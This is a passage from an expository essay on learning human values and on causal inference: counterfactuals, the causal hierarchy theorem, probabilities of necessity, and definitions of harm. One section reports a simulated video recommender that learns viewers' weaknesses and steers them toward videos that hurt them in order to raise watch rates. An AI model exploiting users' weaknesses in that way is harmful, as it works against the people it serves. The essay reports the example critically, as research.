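They hope a few such assumptions will be enough and that a system can learn the rest from data. But Armstrong and Mindermann warn that ruling out degenerate explanations one by one leaves mixtures of them. Even if we assume that the woman wants something, that she wants more than just to perform each act she performs, and that she doesn't always choose the worst option, she might still act automatically on weekdays and want exactly what she does at weekends. We would need to say what a good explanation looks like,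 as well as list bad ones.

Assuming that people are roughly rational works fairly well in ordinary applications. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a system that learned drivers' preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. It also describes economists who inferred Danish car buyers' preferences from the choices they made under very high car taxes, then used the results to predict the effects of taxes that Denmark had never tried. Most drivers probably want a quick and pleasant route, so their choices are good evidence of their preferences. The assumption of rationality is much less safe for gambling or smoking.

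Language models may learn to tell people's goals from their mistakes without anyone writing a list of assumptions. Novels, advice columns and court reports contain many sentences such as "she meant to ring her mother but forgot", which separate what someone wanted to do from how she failed to do it. A model that predicts such sentences well has probably learned much of how people make this distinction.

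This does not refute the theorem, because writing is behaviour too. An anti-greedy woman would say that she cares about the owners precisely because she does not want to say it. Learning values from writing therefore requires assuming that what people write about motives is mostly true. That assumption is modest, and for most practical purposes it is probably the best answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. It is weakest where people do not notice their own mistakes. For example, someone who overpaid for chocolate because of a social security number would be unlikely to mention that influence in a diary. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so a model's assumptions may depend on whose writing it was trained on.

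In *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment*, Worley (2019) proposes choosing between assumptions by how much damage each would do if false. By that standard, it would be safer to assume that people sometimes act against their own interests than that they never do, at least if the machine asks before acting when it is uncertain.

### The danger of learning only part

While developers are still trying out assumptions, their system will know some things about people and not others. Gorman and Armstrong argue that this can be dangerous, because a system that knows people's weaknesses can exploit those weaknesses without offering people anything they value.

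They illustrate this with a simulated website that recommends one video a day from a choice of 1,000. Each video has five features that relate to what viewers enjoy, such as its storyline, and five that relate to their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers. The chance that a viewer watches to the end is

$$e^{-\Delta_R^2 - \Delta_p^2}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the distance between the video and the viewer's preferences, and $\Delta_p$ is the distance between its tricks and the viewer's weaknesses. Watching is worth $10 - 100\Delta_R^2$ to the viewer, compared with 0 for doing something else. The tricks therefore affect whether people watch, but not how much good it does them.

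In a made-up example, one video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.05$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.7$. It is worth 5 to the viewer, who has a 47% chance of finishing it. A second video has $\Delta_R^2 = 0.15$ and $\Delta_p^2 = 0.1$. It is worth −5 to the viewer, who has a 78% chance of finishing it. A system that optimises for finished videos will recommend the second.

Gorman and Armstrong averaged their results over 150 simulated viewers. A system that had information about both preferences and weaknesses, and was designed to get videos watched, succeeded about 77% of the time and left viewers with an average reward of about −2.4. A system that chose the video each viewer would like best got its videos watched only 46% of the time, but gave viewers an average reward of about +3. A third system, which started with information about preferences only, did less harm at first but got worse as it learned the viewers'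 weaknesses. A fourth started with information about weaknesses only, and did the most harm at the start but improved as it learned the viewers' preferences.

They conclude that it is more dangerous for a system to know people's irrationalities than their values. The simulation supports this for systems with the wrong goal, although the result is partly due to giving the tricks no value.

Gorman and Armstrong recommend that systems learn values directly instead of learning biases first and then deducing values from behaviour. This advice is hard to follow. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that a system that watches behaviour cannot separate values from biases without assuming something about the biases. The system could ask people what they value, but Gorman and Armstrong say that people often don't state what they really want.

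## Can counterfactuals be inferred from data?

Even if we agree on enough assumptions about people to say what the woman wants, we may still not know whether she would have handed in the wallet on Tuesday if the platform had been empty, and nobody can rerun Tuesday to find out. A structural causal model implies an answer, but different models imply different answers, so it matters how far data can narrow the choice of model.

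### Computing a counterfactual

Bareinboim and colleagues write a structural causal model as $\langle U, V, F, P(U) \rangle$. $V$ is the set of variables that the model explains, $U$ is the set of background variables, and $P(U)$ gives the probabilities of their values. $F$ contains one function for each variable in $V$:

$$v_i \leftarrow f_i(pa_i, u_i)$$

Here $pa_i$ stands for the values of the variable's direct causes in the model, and $u_i$ for the values of the background variables that affect it. Given the values of the background variables, the functions determine every other variable, so all randomness comes from $P(U)$.

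Suppose a researcher tosses a coin for each of 100 people to decide whether that person finds a wallet in front of a crowd or alone. In one model, 60 of them are honest and hand in the wallet whether or not anyone is watching, 30 are fearful and hand it in only if someone is watching, and 10 never hand it in. The background variable is which of these three types a person is. For simplicity, we count the woman as one of the 100 and ignore her other eleven wallets.

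Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, set out the standard three steps for computing a counterfactual.

1. **Abduction.** Use what happened to update the probabilities of the background variables. The woman handed the wallet in before a crowd, so she is not one of the 10 who never do. Of the remaining 90 people, 60 are honest, so the probability that she is honest is 2/3.
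2. **Action.** Replace the function for the variable we want to change. "Watched" now has the value "no", whatever the coin showed.
3. **Prediction.** Run the altered model with the updated probabilities. An honest woman would still hand the wallet in and a fearful one would not, so the answer is 2/3.

Without the first step, the answer would have been 60%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen person hands in a wallet they find while alone. That is the answer to an interventional question. The counterfactual answer is a little higher because what she did on Tuesday is some evidence that she is honest.

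Answers at the three layers can differ much more than this. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a quarter of patients are naturally resistant to a disease. A drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Doctors mostly give it to people with high blood pressure, which only resistant patients have in this model. About 74% of patients who take the drug survive, compared with 32% of those who do not. But if everyone had to take it, only 25% would survive, compared with 40% if nobody took it. Of the untreated patients who died, only about 2% would have lived if they had taken the drug.

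Anyone who knows the whole model can calculate all of these figures. In practice researchers rarely do, and have to work back from data.

### Two coins

A small example that Bareinboim and colleagues adapt from Pearl shows how inferring counterfactuals from data can fail. A researcher tosses a fair coin to decide whether a patient gets a treatment ($X = 1$) or not ($X = 0$). A second fair coin, $U$, is hidden. $Y = 1$ means that the patient recovers. In the first model, $Y$ equals $U$. In the second, $Y$ is 1 exactly when $X$ and $U$ differ.

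| Treatment $X$ | Hidden coin $U$ | $Y$ in the first model | $Y$ in the second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In both models, half of the treated patients and half of the untreated patients recover. The recovery rate would still be one half if everybody or nobody were treated. No observation or experiment on $X$ and $Y$ can therefore distinguish the two models, however many patients take part.

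The two models differ on what would have happened without the treatment to a patient who had it and did not recover. In the first model, her hidden coin must have been 0, and she would not have recovered without the treatment either, because it never affects anyone. In the second, her coin must have been 1, and she would have recovered without the treatment, because it always changes the outcome. It helps half of the patients and harms the other half, so its average effect is zero.

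Sometimes we know which kind of model is right. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which someone offers you $10,000 for predicting a coin flip. You say heads and lose. Saying heads rather than tails made no difference to your chances, but since you lost, saying tails would have won you the money. Records of a million such bets would look just like the patients' records, with people winning half the time whether they said heads or tails. We couldn't infer from these win rates alone that tails would have won, but we are still sure of it because we know the rules of the bet and assume that what you said did not affect the coin.

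### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the two-coin example is typical. They say that one layer "collapses" to a lower one if the facts on the lower layer settle everything on the higher one. Write $M^*$ for the true model and $M \sim_i M^*$ when a model $M$ agrees with it about everything on layer $i$. The counterfactual layer collapses to the interventional one if, for every model $M$ of the same variables,

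$$M \sim_2 M^* \;\Rightarrow\; M \sim_3 M^*$$

The causal hierarchy theorem states that layers almost never collapse, in the exact sense that the models in which any collapse occurs have measure zero. If you pick a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability of picking exactly one half is zero, even though it is possible. Similarly, the probability that a structural causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has a collapse is zero.

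In exceptional cases, experimental data do determine counterfactuals. Suppose an experimenter sets $X$ by flipping a coin, and $Y$ always copies $X$. She can then infer what $Y$ would have been in each case had the coin landed the other way, because hidden factors make no difference to $Y$ once $X$ is set.

Observations never determine the results of all experiments, because for every model, some other model predicts the same observations but a different result for some experiment. For the step from experiments to counterfactuals, the proof takes the true model and two settings of its background variables that lead to different outcomes. Swapping those outcomes with a small probability can leave every experimental result unchanged while changing what would have happened to particular individuals.

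Some statisticians distrust measure-zero arguments because the result may depend on the choice of measure. Ibeling and Icard (2021), in *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, avoid this problem by defining closeness between causal models and showing that the models with a collapse form a "meager" set. Such a set consists of countably many pieces, each so sparse that every region of the space contains a smaller region free of it. A known result links this kind of closeness to the hypotheses that statistics can verify. Together, these results imply that no amount of data could verify that a collapse has occurred. Nor can data verify any assumption that would generally let us infer counterfactual probabilities from experiments, even if we know the order in which the variables occur.

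The theorem is less of a problem for value learning than it sounds. Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general proof that causal inference is impossible. It applies to data without assumptions, and much of their field studies which assumptions are enough to answer which questions. The theorem also proves only that *some* question on the higher layer stays open. Others may have definite answers, and even an open question may have a narrow range of possible answers.

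The theorem also applies to a fixed list of variables. A survey of where owners look would add a third variable to the railway's experiment, and might settle whether the man's choice kept one owner from getting her wallet back. The data would then leave open new counterfactuals about that variable, such as whether a particular owner would have gone to the office if the queue had been shorter. But a court that only wants to know about the wallet would not need to answer those.

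### What a randomised experiment can show about one case

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, work out how much data can say about individual cases when nobody makes any assumption about the mechanism. Their main quantity is the **probability of necessity**, PN. Suppose that someone was exposed to something ($x$) and suffered an injury ($y$). PN is the probability that she would have escaped the injury ($y'$) without the exposure ($x'$):

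$$PN = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y)$$

If a coin toss decided who was exposed, then

$$\frac{\max[0,\; P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)} \;\le\; PN \;\le\; \frac{\min[P(y \mid x),\; P(y' \mid x')]}{P(y \mid x)}$$

If injury occurs in 60% of exposed people and 20% of unexposed people, the lower limit is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6, or 2/3, and the upper limit is 0.6/0.6, or 1.

An example with 100 exposed people, 60 of them injured, shows why. Because a coin decided who was exposed, about 20 of the 100 would have been injured without the exposure. At one extreme, all 20 are among the 60 who were injured. The exposure caused the other 40 injuries, so PN is 40/60, or 2/3. At the other extreme, all 20 are among the 40 who were not injured, because the exposure protected them. Then none of the 60 would have been injured without it, and PN is 1.

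So an injured person who sues can show that the exposure "more likely than not" caused her injury, even though nobody knows the exact probability. Tian and Pearl also prove that the limits are sharp, so no analysis of the same data could narrow them without a further assumption.

The natural assumption, which Tian and Pearl call **monotonicity**, is that exposure never prevents an injury. All 20 of the people who would have been injured anyway are then among the 60, so PN is exactly 2/3.

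Courts have often used the simpler test of whether exposure more than doubles the risk. Tian and Pearl show that passing this test guarantees a PN above one half, provided that nothing else affects both the exposure and the injury. But failing the test does not show that PN is below one half. In the railway's experiment, leaving a wallet on the platform raised the owner's risk of losing it from 12% to 20%, which is less than double. According to the formula, the probability that the man's choice made the difference could be anywhere from 40% to 100%. Models A and B, which gave those two figures, are the extreme cases.

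Assuming monotonicity would select model A and clear the man. Here, monotonicity means that handing in a wallet never causes its owner to lose it. In model B, handing it in does cause the loss for the 12 people in every 100 who only search the platform. If a court assumed monotonicity because it gives a single number, the assumption would decide the case.

The limits are much closer together for the woman who handed in the wallet on Tuesday. In the experiment with 100 people, 90% of those watched and 60% of those alone handed the wallet in. The formula puts the probability that the crowd made the difference between 1/3 and 4/9, so the probability that she would have handed the wallet in anyway is between 56% and 67%. The three-step calculation gave 67% because it assumed that nobody is so shy that they hand wallets in only when alone. If 10 of the 100 were like that, the answer would be 56%.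 The assumption is untested, but it makes little difference here.

The range narrows further as outcomes come closer to depending only on $X$. If a lamp is on 99.9% of the time when the switch is down and 0.1% of the time when it is up, an experimenter can be at least 99.8% sure that flipping the switch would have turned the lamp off. The causal hierarchy theorem still applies, but the remaining uncertainty is too small to matter to someone choosing a lamp.

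*Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the bounds to outcomes with several ordered grades, such as no injury, mild injury and severe injury. With more than two grades, monotonicity narrows the range but no longer fixes a single value, so finding that value requires a stronger assumption.

### Adding ordinary records to an experiment

Combining a randomized experiment with ordinary records, in which people choose for themselves, can settle questions that neither can settle alone. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an imaginary lawsuit. Mr. A chose to take a painkiller and died, and his family blames the drug. These are the deaths per thousand patients.

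| | With the drug | Without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| A coin decides | 16 | 14 |
| Patients decide | 2 | 28 |

The manufacturer points to the experiment, in which the drug hardly raises the death rate. Half of all patients choose the drug when they can, and those who refused it and died make up 14 in every thousand patients overall. The experiment shows that if nobody took the drug, 14 in every thousand would die. Those who refused it already account for all of these deaths, so none of the patients who chose the drug would have died without it. Mr. A chose the drug and died, so the drug killed him.

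The argument is valid and requires no assumption about how the drug works, but its conclusion is very sensitive to small changes in the data. If the experiment had found 15 deaths per thousand without the drug instead of 14, the lower limit on PN would fall from 100% to 0. Tian and Pearl say that they contrived the numbers and ignored sampling error, but a real court would have to take sampling error into account.

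Past choices can matter for future decisions as well as for blame. Mr. B has refused the same drug so far and survived, and wonders how risky it would be to start. In the records 0.2% of people who take the drug die, and in the experiment 1.6% do. Neither figure measures his risk, because his refusal and survival are evidence about what kind of patient he is. Tian and Pearl calculate that his risk is between 0.2% and 3.1%, or exactly 0.2% if the drug never prevents a death. They suggest measuring it by running a trial only on people who have so far gone without the drug.

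Experiments can thus answer some questions that look counterfactual. In their 2025 report *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, Yang and Bareinboim discuss a procedure called counterfactual randomisation. Suppose researchers want to know how a diet would affect people who would not have chosen it. They could find out which diet each person would choose, then toss a coin to decide which one they get. The results for people whose choice differed from their assignment would answer the question.

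Researchers can learn which diet a person would have chosen and still give her a different one, but they cannot give her both at once. So no randomised experiment can measure how many people would do well on one diet *and* badly on the other, which is what distinguishes the two models with coins.

### Methods that add assumptions

When the range of possible answers is too wide to be useful, researchers have to make assumptions to narrow it. Kaddour and colleagues warn that the assumptions in causal machine learning often cannot be tested with the available data, and that some cannot be tested with any data.

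Researchers can replace the equations in a structural causal model with neural networks. They supply a diagram of which variables affect which, and train the networks to reproduce the data. A flexible network can reproduce the patients' records by copying either of the two models with coins, so a good fit doesn't show which model is right. Researchers can learn more by looking for two sets of networks that fit the data equally well, one giving the highest possible answer to the counterfactual question and the other the lowest. If the two answers are the same, the data and the diagram identify the quantity.

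Another approach assumes that each mechanism is invertible, so anyone who knows the causes and the outcome can work out the hidden factor, which makes abduction easy. But both of the models with coins are invertible, and they still disagree. The approach needs a further assumption, for example that a higher value of the hidden factor always pushes the outcome in the same direction. If the hidden factor is a student's ability, and ability is all that matters apart from the teaching, then a student who came thirtieth out of a hundred tutored students would also have come thirtieth if none of them had been tutored. This assumption rules out the second model with coins, where a hidden 1 means recovery for untreated patients and no recovery for treated ones, but nothing in the patients' records supports the assumption. It is plausible for ability and exam marks, and much less so for a person's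 character and what she does with a wallet, since the same shyness could make her act differently in a crowd and alone.

More cautious methods use algorithms to compute a range of possible answers. In *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals*, a bachelor's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Maringgele (2025) compared several of these algorithms on thousands of simulated datasets and released software for running them. In his hypothetical example, an educational programme has no effect on average, but an analysis shows that it helped between 12% and 23% of students.

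The following figures would give that range. Half of the students pass if everyone attends, and half pass if nobody does. When students choose for themselves, 47% attend and pass, 8% attend and fail, 15% stay away and pass, and 30% stay away and fail. If nobody attended, the 50% who passed would include the 15% who already stay away and pass, so the other 35% must be students who now attend. But 47% attend and pass, so at least 12% pass only because of the programme. Similar reasoning about the other groups gives the upper limit of 23%. Because the average effect is zero, the programme must also make between 12% and 23% of students fail.

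A fourth approach is to choose experiments that show which of several models is wrong. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 60,000 images of handwritten digits in which ink colour always went with digit size. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. When the researchers edited a single digit so that colour and size no longer matched, the networks' answers differed from the shape-based labels 26% of the time. More images of the original kind would not have revealed this, because colour and size always matched in those.

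Their method keeps a list of models that fit everything observed so far. It makes an edit whose result those models predict differently, discards the ones that were wrong, and stops when the remaining models agree on every permitted edit. This took 13.6 edits per image on average. The remaining models then agreed with the network on every permitted edit, provided the initial list included a correct model. If it didn't, the method could falsely guarantee this agreement without warning. In one such case, twenty extra random edits exposed 69% of the false guarantees.

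Because a neural network is a program, these researchers could also give it the same image again with one digit changed and everything else exactly as before, which nobody studying people can do. Counterfactuals about what an AI system would have done are therefore much easier to establish than counterfactuals about the people whose values it is supposed to learn.

### What a robust agent must have learned

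An AI system might pick up causal knowledge while learning to act well, even if nobody designed it to. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that in some settings it must do so.

Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment that may change. Each change is an intervention, such as fixing a variable or shifting its value. A mixture of changes applies each one with a certain probability. They show that if an agent has zero regret under every mixture, then for almost all decision problems its choices reveal the causal model of everything that affects its success. If its regret is small but not zero, its choices reveal an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret.

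The proof works by finding the points at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a machine finds a wallet and can leave it on the platform or take it to the office. The owner will look in only one of the two places, and the machine succeeds if it chooses the right one. An observer wants to know the probability $p$ that owners search the platform. With probability $q$, a loudspeaker tells the owner to search the platform, and she obeys. Otherwise she does what she would have done anyway. The machine knows $q$, and should leave the wallet where it is once

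$$q + (1 - q)\,p > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

If the machine switches from the office to the platform when $q$ reaches 0.375, then $p$ must be 0.2, so the observer has learned a fact about owners purely from the machine's choices. The observer can then change other things, such as the length of the queue at the office, and repeat the procedure to find out what affects where owners look.

Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an agent with an accurate causal model can find good policies under all these changes. Such causal knowledge is therefore necessary and sufficient for robustness in their setting. In the last section, a medical system's behaviour in one environment was consistent with two different internal models. Here the observer can watch the agent in every environment, which removes the ambiguity.

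The theorem's conditions are demanding. It requires "every mixture of changes", which is far more than any real system has faced. The observer must also know the agent's goal, which the last section showed is hard to establish for people. Finally, the agent's decision must not affect its result by changing the environment. This last condition allows a program that classifies images, but excludes one whose actions change its situation, as most morally important actions do.

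The agent also need not have learned anything beyond the interventional layer. Richens and Everitt recover a causal Bayesian network, which describes how the probabilities of events change when someone intervenes. Both coin models predict the same result for every intervention on the treatment, so an agent could do perfectly in either world and have no view about whether a particular patient would have recovered without the treatment. As the railway example suggested, this matters mainly for a system that assigns blame or has to avoid leaving any individual worse off.

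The result also limits what training can achieve. If an agent needs a causal model to perform well under every change, it can learn to do so only if its training data and built-in assumptions are together enough to identify that model.

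## Does avoiding harm require counterfactuals about individuals?

Suppose a doctor can choose between two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die of the disease. Treatment 2 cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. With either one, 80 of every 100 patients recover. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) says that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1, because nobody who dies after taking it would have lived without it. A system that compares only recovery rates would rank the two treatments equally.

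### What the trial leaves open

Richens and colleagues model the patients with three independent hidden traits. Half of the patients are robust, meaning they would recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. This is what happens to 100 patients under each treatment.

| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
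| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, and would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

The last row is the harm, which is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 per patient for treatment 2.

A randomised trial would show that 50% of untreated patients recover, and 80% of those on each treatment, but it would not produce this table. For each treatment, the 20 patients in every 100 who die might all have died anyway, or they might all have been among the 50 who would have recovered untreated. The trial figures are therefore consistent with any harm from 0 to 0.2. A post-mortem could show that treatment 2 killed someone, but not whether the disease would have killed them otherwise.

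### Harm relative to a default

Richens and colleagues start from what they call the most widely accepted definition of harm, the counterfactual comparative account. On this account, an action harms someone if she would have been better off had nobody performed it. They replace "had nobody performed it" with a comparison to some stated default action $\bar a$, such as giving a placebo. If the action was $a$, the circumstances were $x$ and the outcome was $y$, then the harm is

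$$h(a,x,y) = \sum_{y^*} P(Y_{\bar a} = y^* \mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\; U(\bar a,x,y^*) - U(a,x,y)\}$$

Here $U$ is the person's utility, and $y^*$ ranges over the outcomes that the default might have produced for her. The formula counts only the cases in which she would have done better under the default. The benefit $b$ has the same form with the two utilities swapped. Averaged over outcomes, the two add up in a simple way:

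$$E[U \mid a] - E[U \mid \bar a] = E[b \mid a] - E[h \mid a]$$

If recovery is worth 1 and death 0, both treatments improve on no treatment by 0.3. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3 and no harm, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 and a harm of 0.1. Someone who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them, because an extra unit of harm always cancels an extra unit of benefit.

To make a system care, Richens and colleagues have it maximise a "harm-penalised utility":

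$$V = U - \lambda h$$

The number $\lambda$ measures aversion to harm. At $\lambda = 1$, the system accepts one more unit of harm only in return for at least two more units of benefit. Treatment 1 scores 0.8 whatever $\lambda$ is, and treatment 2 scores $0.8 - 0.1\lambda$, so the system prefers treatment 1 whenever $\lambda$ is positive.

Penalising risk instead of harm can lead to different choices. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply her stake by anything up to 20, cancel the investment, or make a trade that adds $10 to whatever she gets. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, because the trade leaves the variance unchanged, and changing the size of the stake or cancelling the investment always scores better. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade once $\lambda$ reaches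 about 12, because the trade can only help her. Below that, it multiplies her stake by 20, because the expected gain outweighs the penalty.

### The theorems

Developers can sometimes get the right behaviour without counterfactuals by rewarding it directly. For example, clinicians who know about the allergy could penalise deaths after treatment 2 more heavily than deaths after treatment 1, and a system trained on their feedback would choose treatment 1. But Richens and colleagues prove that no such fix works in every environment.

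They call an action **strictly harmful** if another action has at least as much expected utility and less expected harm. Treatment 2 is strictly harmful because treatment 1 is expected to do at least as well with less harm. An objective is strictly harmful in an environment if some policy that maximises it takes a strictly harmful action. A factual objective can be any function $J(a,x,y)$ of the action, the circumstances and the outcome, including a reward model learned from human feedback.

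The theorems are about changes in how outcomes depend on actions, as when a drug reaches a population with different allergies. They assume that no hidden factor affects both the choice of action and the outcome. They also require "outcome dependence", which means that for any two of the actions in question, the best result of one is better than the worst result of the other. A patient who would rather die treated than survive untreated would break this condition.

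- **Theorem 3.** If outcome dependence holds for the default action and one other, then some change in the outcome distribution makes maximising the person's own expected utility strictly harmful.
- **Theorem 4.** If it holds for the default action and two others, then for every factual objective there is some change in the outcome distribution that makes that objective strictly harmful.

Retraining doesn't help, because the theorems still hold even if the system collects unlimited data after the change and learns the new recovery rates perfectly.

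The proof of Theorem 4 uses environments with identical outcome data but different amounts of harm. Suppose a hospital has drugs A and B, and 80% of patients recover with either. B harms 10% of patients in both environments, while A harms nobody in the first and 20% in the second. Each drug's score under a factual objective has to be the same in both environments, because the recorded actions and outcomes are the same. If A scores higher, the system does needless harm in the second environment, and if B scores higher, it does so in the first. If they tie, the objective allows the more harmful drug in both.

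The clinicians' penalty fails for this reason. It applies to deaths after treatment 2, whatever their cause, so the system would keep avoiding treatment 2 even if treatment 1 became the one that killed people who would otherwise have lived. The clinicians could revise the penalty, but they would first have to discover the change, which the recovery rates might not reveal.

By contrast, by Theorem 2, the harm-penalised objective is never strictly harmful in any environment if $\lambda$ is positive. This comparison makes the harm-penalised system look better than it is, because the theorem assumes that the system has the correct causal model of its environment. In the hospital with drugs A and B, the outcome data do not show which model is correct, and a harm-penalised system with the wrong model would also choose the wrong drug. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that nobody is likely to have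 the true model in complex settings and suggest using the upper limit on harm instead.

Theorem 4 therefore shows that a factual objective cannot guarantee the avoidance of needless harm. It doesn't show that a counterfactual objective can do so from the same data, how often the damaging changes occur, or how much harm they cause.

### A safer dose of aripiprazole

Richens and colleagues apply their method to aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. They use a published model, fitted to several randomised trials, that predicts how much a daily dose will reduce a patient's symptoms. The default is a dose of zero, so the drug harms a patient if her symptoms end up worse than they would have been without it.

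The average effect is greatest at 19.3 mg a day. With $\lambda = 100$, the best dose falls to 17.3 mg. Near the peak, small improvements in symptoms come with large proportional increases in harm, so a lower dose can cut expected harm by 90% while losing only 2% of the effect.

The 90% is less impressive in absolute terms. With the paper's formula and parameters, the expected harm at 19.3 mg is about 0.005 points on the symptom scale, compared with an expected improvement of about 10 points. This is why $\lambda$ has to be so large before the dose changes much. The model also leaves out side effects, which patients might regard as the main harm of an antipsychotic. And the figures depend on assumptions about individuals. One is that the random noise in a patient's result would have been the same at zero dose, which no trial can check.

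### Who chooses the default?

How much harm an action does depends on the default we compare it with. We can use the model of the two treatments to work out the harm of each option under three defaults.

| Default | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0 |

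If treatment 2 is the default, treatment 1 becomes the strictly harmful choice, so a harm-averse system will prescribe treatment 2, which kills 20% of patients. The patients, drugs and causal model are the same in every row.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, object to using no treatment as the default, because a hospital that treated nobody would then harm nobody. They add that a sufficiently harm-averse doctor would prefer treating nobody to giving treatment 2. In the model, this happens when $\lambda$ is above 3, and 50 of every 100 patients then die instead of 20.

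Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that using it doesn't imply it is morally right. If clinical guidelines require treatment 1 and a doctor gives nothing, the natural comparison is with treatment 1, and by that standard the doctor has done harm. A passing stranger who gives nothing has failed to help but has not done harm. Similarly, someone who doesn't give Bob a set of golf clubs has not harmed him, unless she works in a golf shop and he has already paid for them.

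These answers are sensible, but they come from beliefs about what doctors, strangers and shop assistants owe people. Richens and colleagues leave the choice of default to whoever is asking. In inverse reinforcement learning terms, the default is a normative assumption, and even a perfect causal model would not provide it.

### When someone else would have done it anyway

As with the two poisoners, a comparison with what would have happened can excuse people who seem plainly guilty. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost them either way, so by the basic definition Alice has not harmed him. In a more serious example from *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022), a military drone bombs a refugee camp by mistake when rebels nearby were about to kill everyone in it.

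Richens and colleagues handle such cases by measuring harm along particular causal paths. Alice's theft affects Bob directly, and indirectly by stopping Eve. To isolate the direct effect, the analyst asks what Bob would have had if Alice had not robbed him and Eve had still held back, as she in fact did. He would have kept his clubs, so the direct harm is the whole value of the clubs.

But sometimes the indirect effect is what matters. Suppose Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to stop Eve, shoots Bob so that he dies painlessly. Many people would say Alice did not harm him, because her purpose was to spare him something worse. Richens and colleagues compare this with a thief who takes $1 from Bob and thereby prevents another thief from taking his only $2. The two cases have the same causal model with different labels, yet the first thief seems to have harmed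 Bob and Alice does not.

Richens and colleagues conclude that "did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone specifies which kind of harm is meant. Beckers and colleagues had complained that this account does not explain when to restrict the paths, and Richens and colleagues answer that scientists who study causal effects also have to choose which paths to include. That is true, but a machine that has to decide whether to act needs a rule for choosing, and the examples of the shooter and the thief show that the causal model cannot provide one.

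### A rival definition

Beckers and colleagues replace the default action with a default utility $d$, which is the level of well-being that someone could reasonably expect. An action harms a person if her outcome is worse than $d$, and if the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The amount of harm relative to a better outcome $o'$ is

$$\max\big(0,\; \min(d, U(o')) - U(o)\big)$$

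where $o$ is the actual outcome, and the total harm is the largest such figure over all the alternatives. In one of their examples, the customary tip for a meal is $20, but the diner has only $5 in cash. If she leaves $1, the harm to the waiter is the missing $4, since she could not have given him the rest.

Their test of causation also differs from asking "would it have happened otherwise?" because it lets the analyst hold some actual events fixed. In the drone case, the rebels never attacked. If we hold that fixed and suppose the drone did not bomb the camp, the refugees survive, so by this test the drone caused their deaths.

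With a cure as the default, treatment 2 harms, under this definition, all 20 of the patients in every 100 whom it kills, including the 10 who would have died of the disease. Treatment 1 fails to save 20 patients in every 100, and it harms the 16 of them who would have survived with treatment 2. Beckers and colleagues therefore agree that treatment 1 is less harmful, though they find a smaller difference.

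Richens and colleagues think it strange to say that treatment 1 harms anyone, since no patient does worse with it than without it. They argue that doctors usually measure a drug's harms against a placebo and would call treatment 1 less effective for those 16 patients, not harmful. In their counterexample, a soldier is drowning, and his officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sharpshooter will fire if the officer attempts a rescue, and a second will fire if he does not. The second shoots the soldier dead. The soldier would have died whatever the officer did. But if we hold fixed the fact that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

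They also raise a practical problem. A program applying the rival definition may have to search through every alternative action and every set of facts to hold fixed, which takes too long in large models. Beckers and colleagues expect most real cases to involve too few variables for this to matter.

The rival definition still requires counterfactuals about individuals. The figure of 16 depends on the assumption that the effects of the two treatments are independent. If everyone whom treatment 1 fails to save were also allergic to treatment 2, the figure would be 0, and if none of them were, it would be 20. Researchers cannot tell from a trial which of these figures is correct. But the definition makes treatment 2's harm easier to measure, because a post-mortem that identified the allergic reaction would be nearly enough.

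### Should doctors use figures they cannot check?

Statisticians have had a similar dispute about precision medicine, which Beckers and colleagues review in an expanded version of *Quantifying Harm* from 2026. According to their review, Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule that a doctor should give a treatment if its average effect is positive. Sarvet and Stensrud agree, and extend the rule to utilities that depend on the treatment as well as the outcome. Mueller and Pearl want doctors to consider separately how many patients a treatment saves and how many it kills, and seem to favour treating only if

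$$P(\text{benefit}) > (1+\lambda)\,P(\text{harm})$$

for some $\lambda$ that is at least 0. If $\lambda$ is 0, this is the standard rule, because the average effect equals benefit minus harm.

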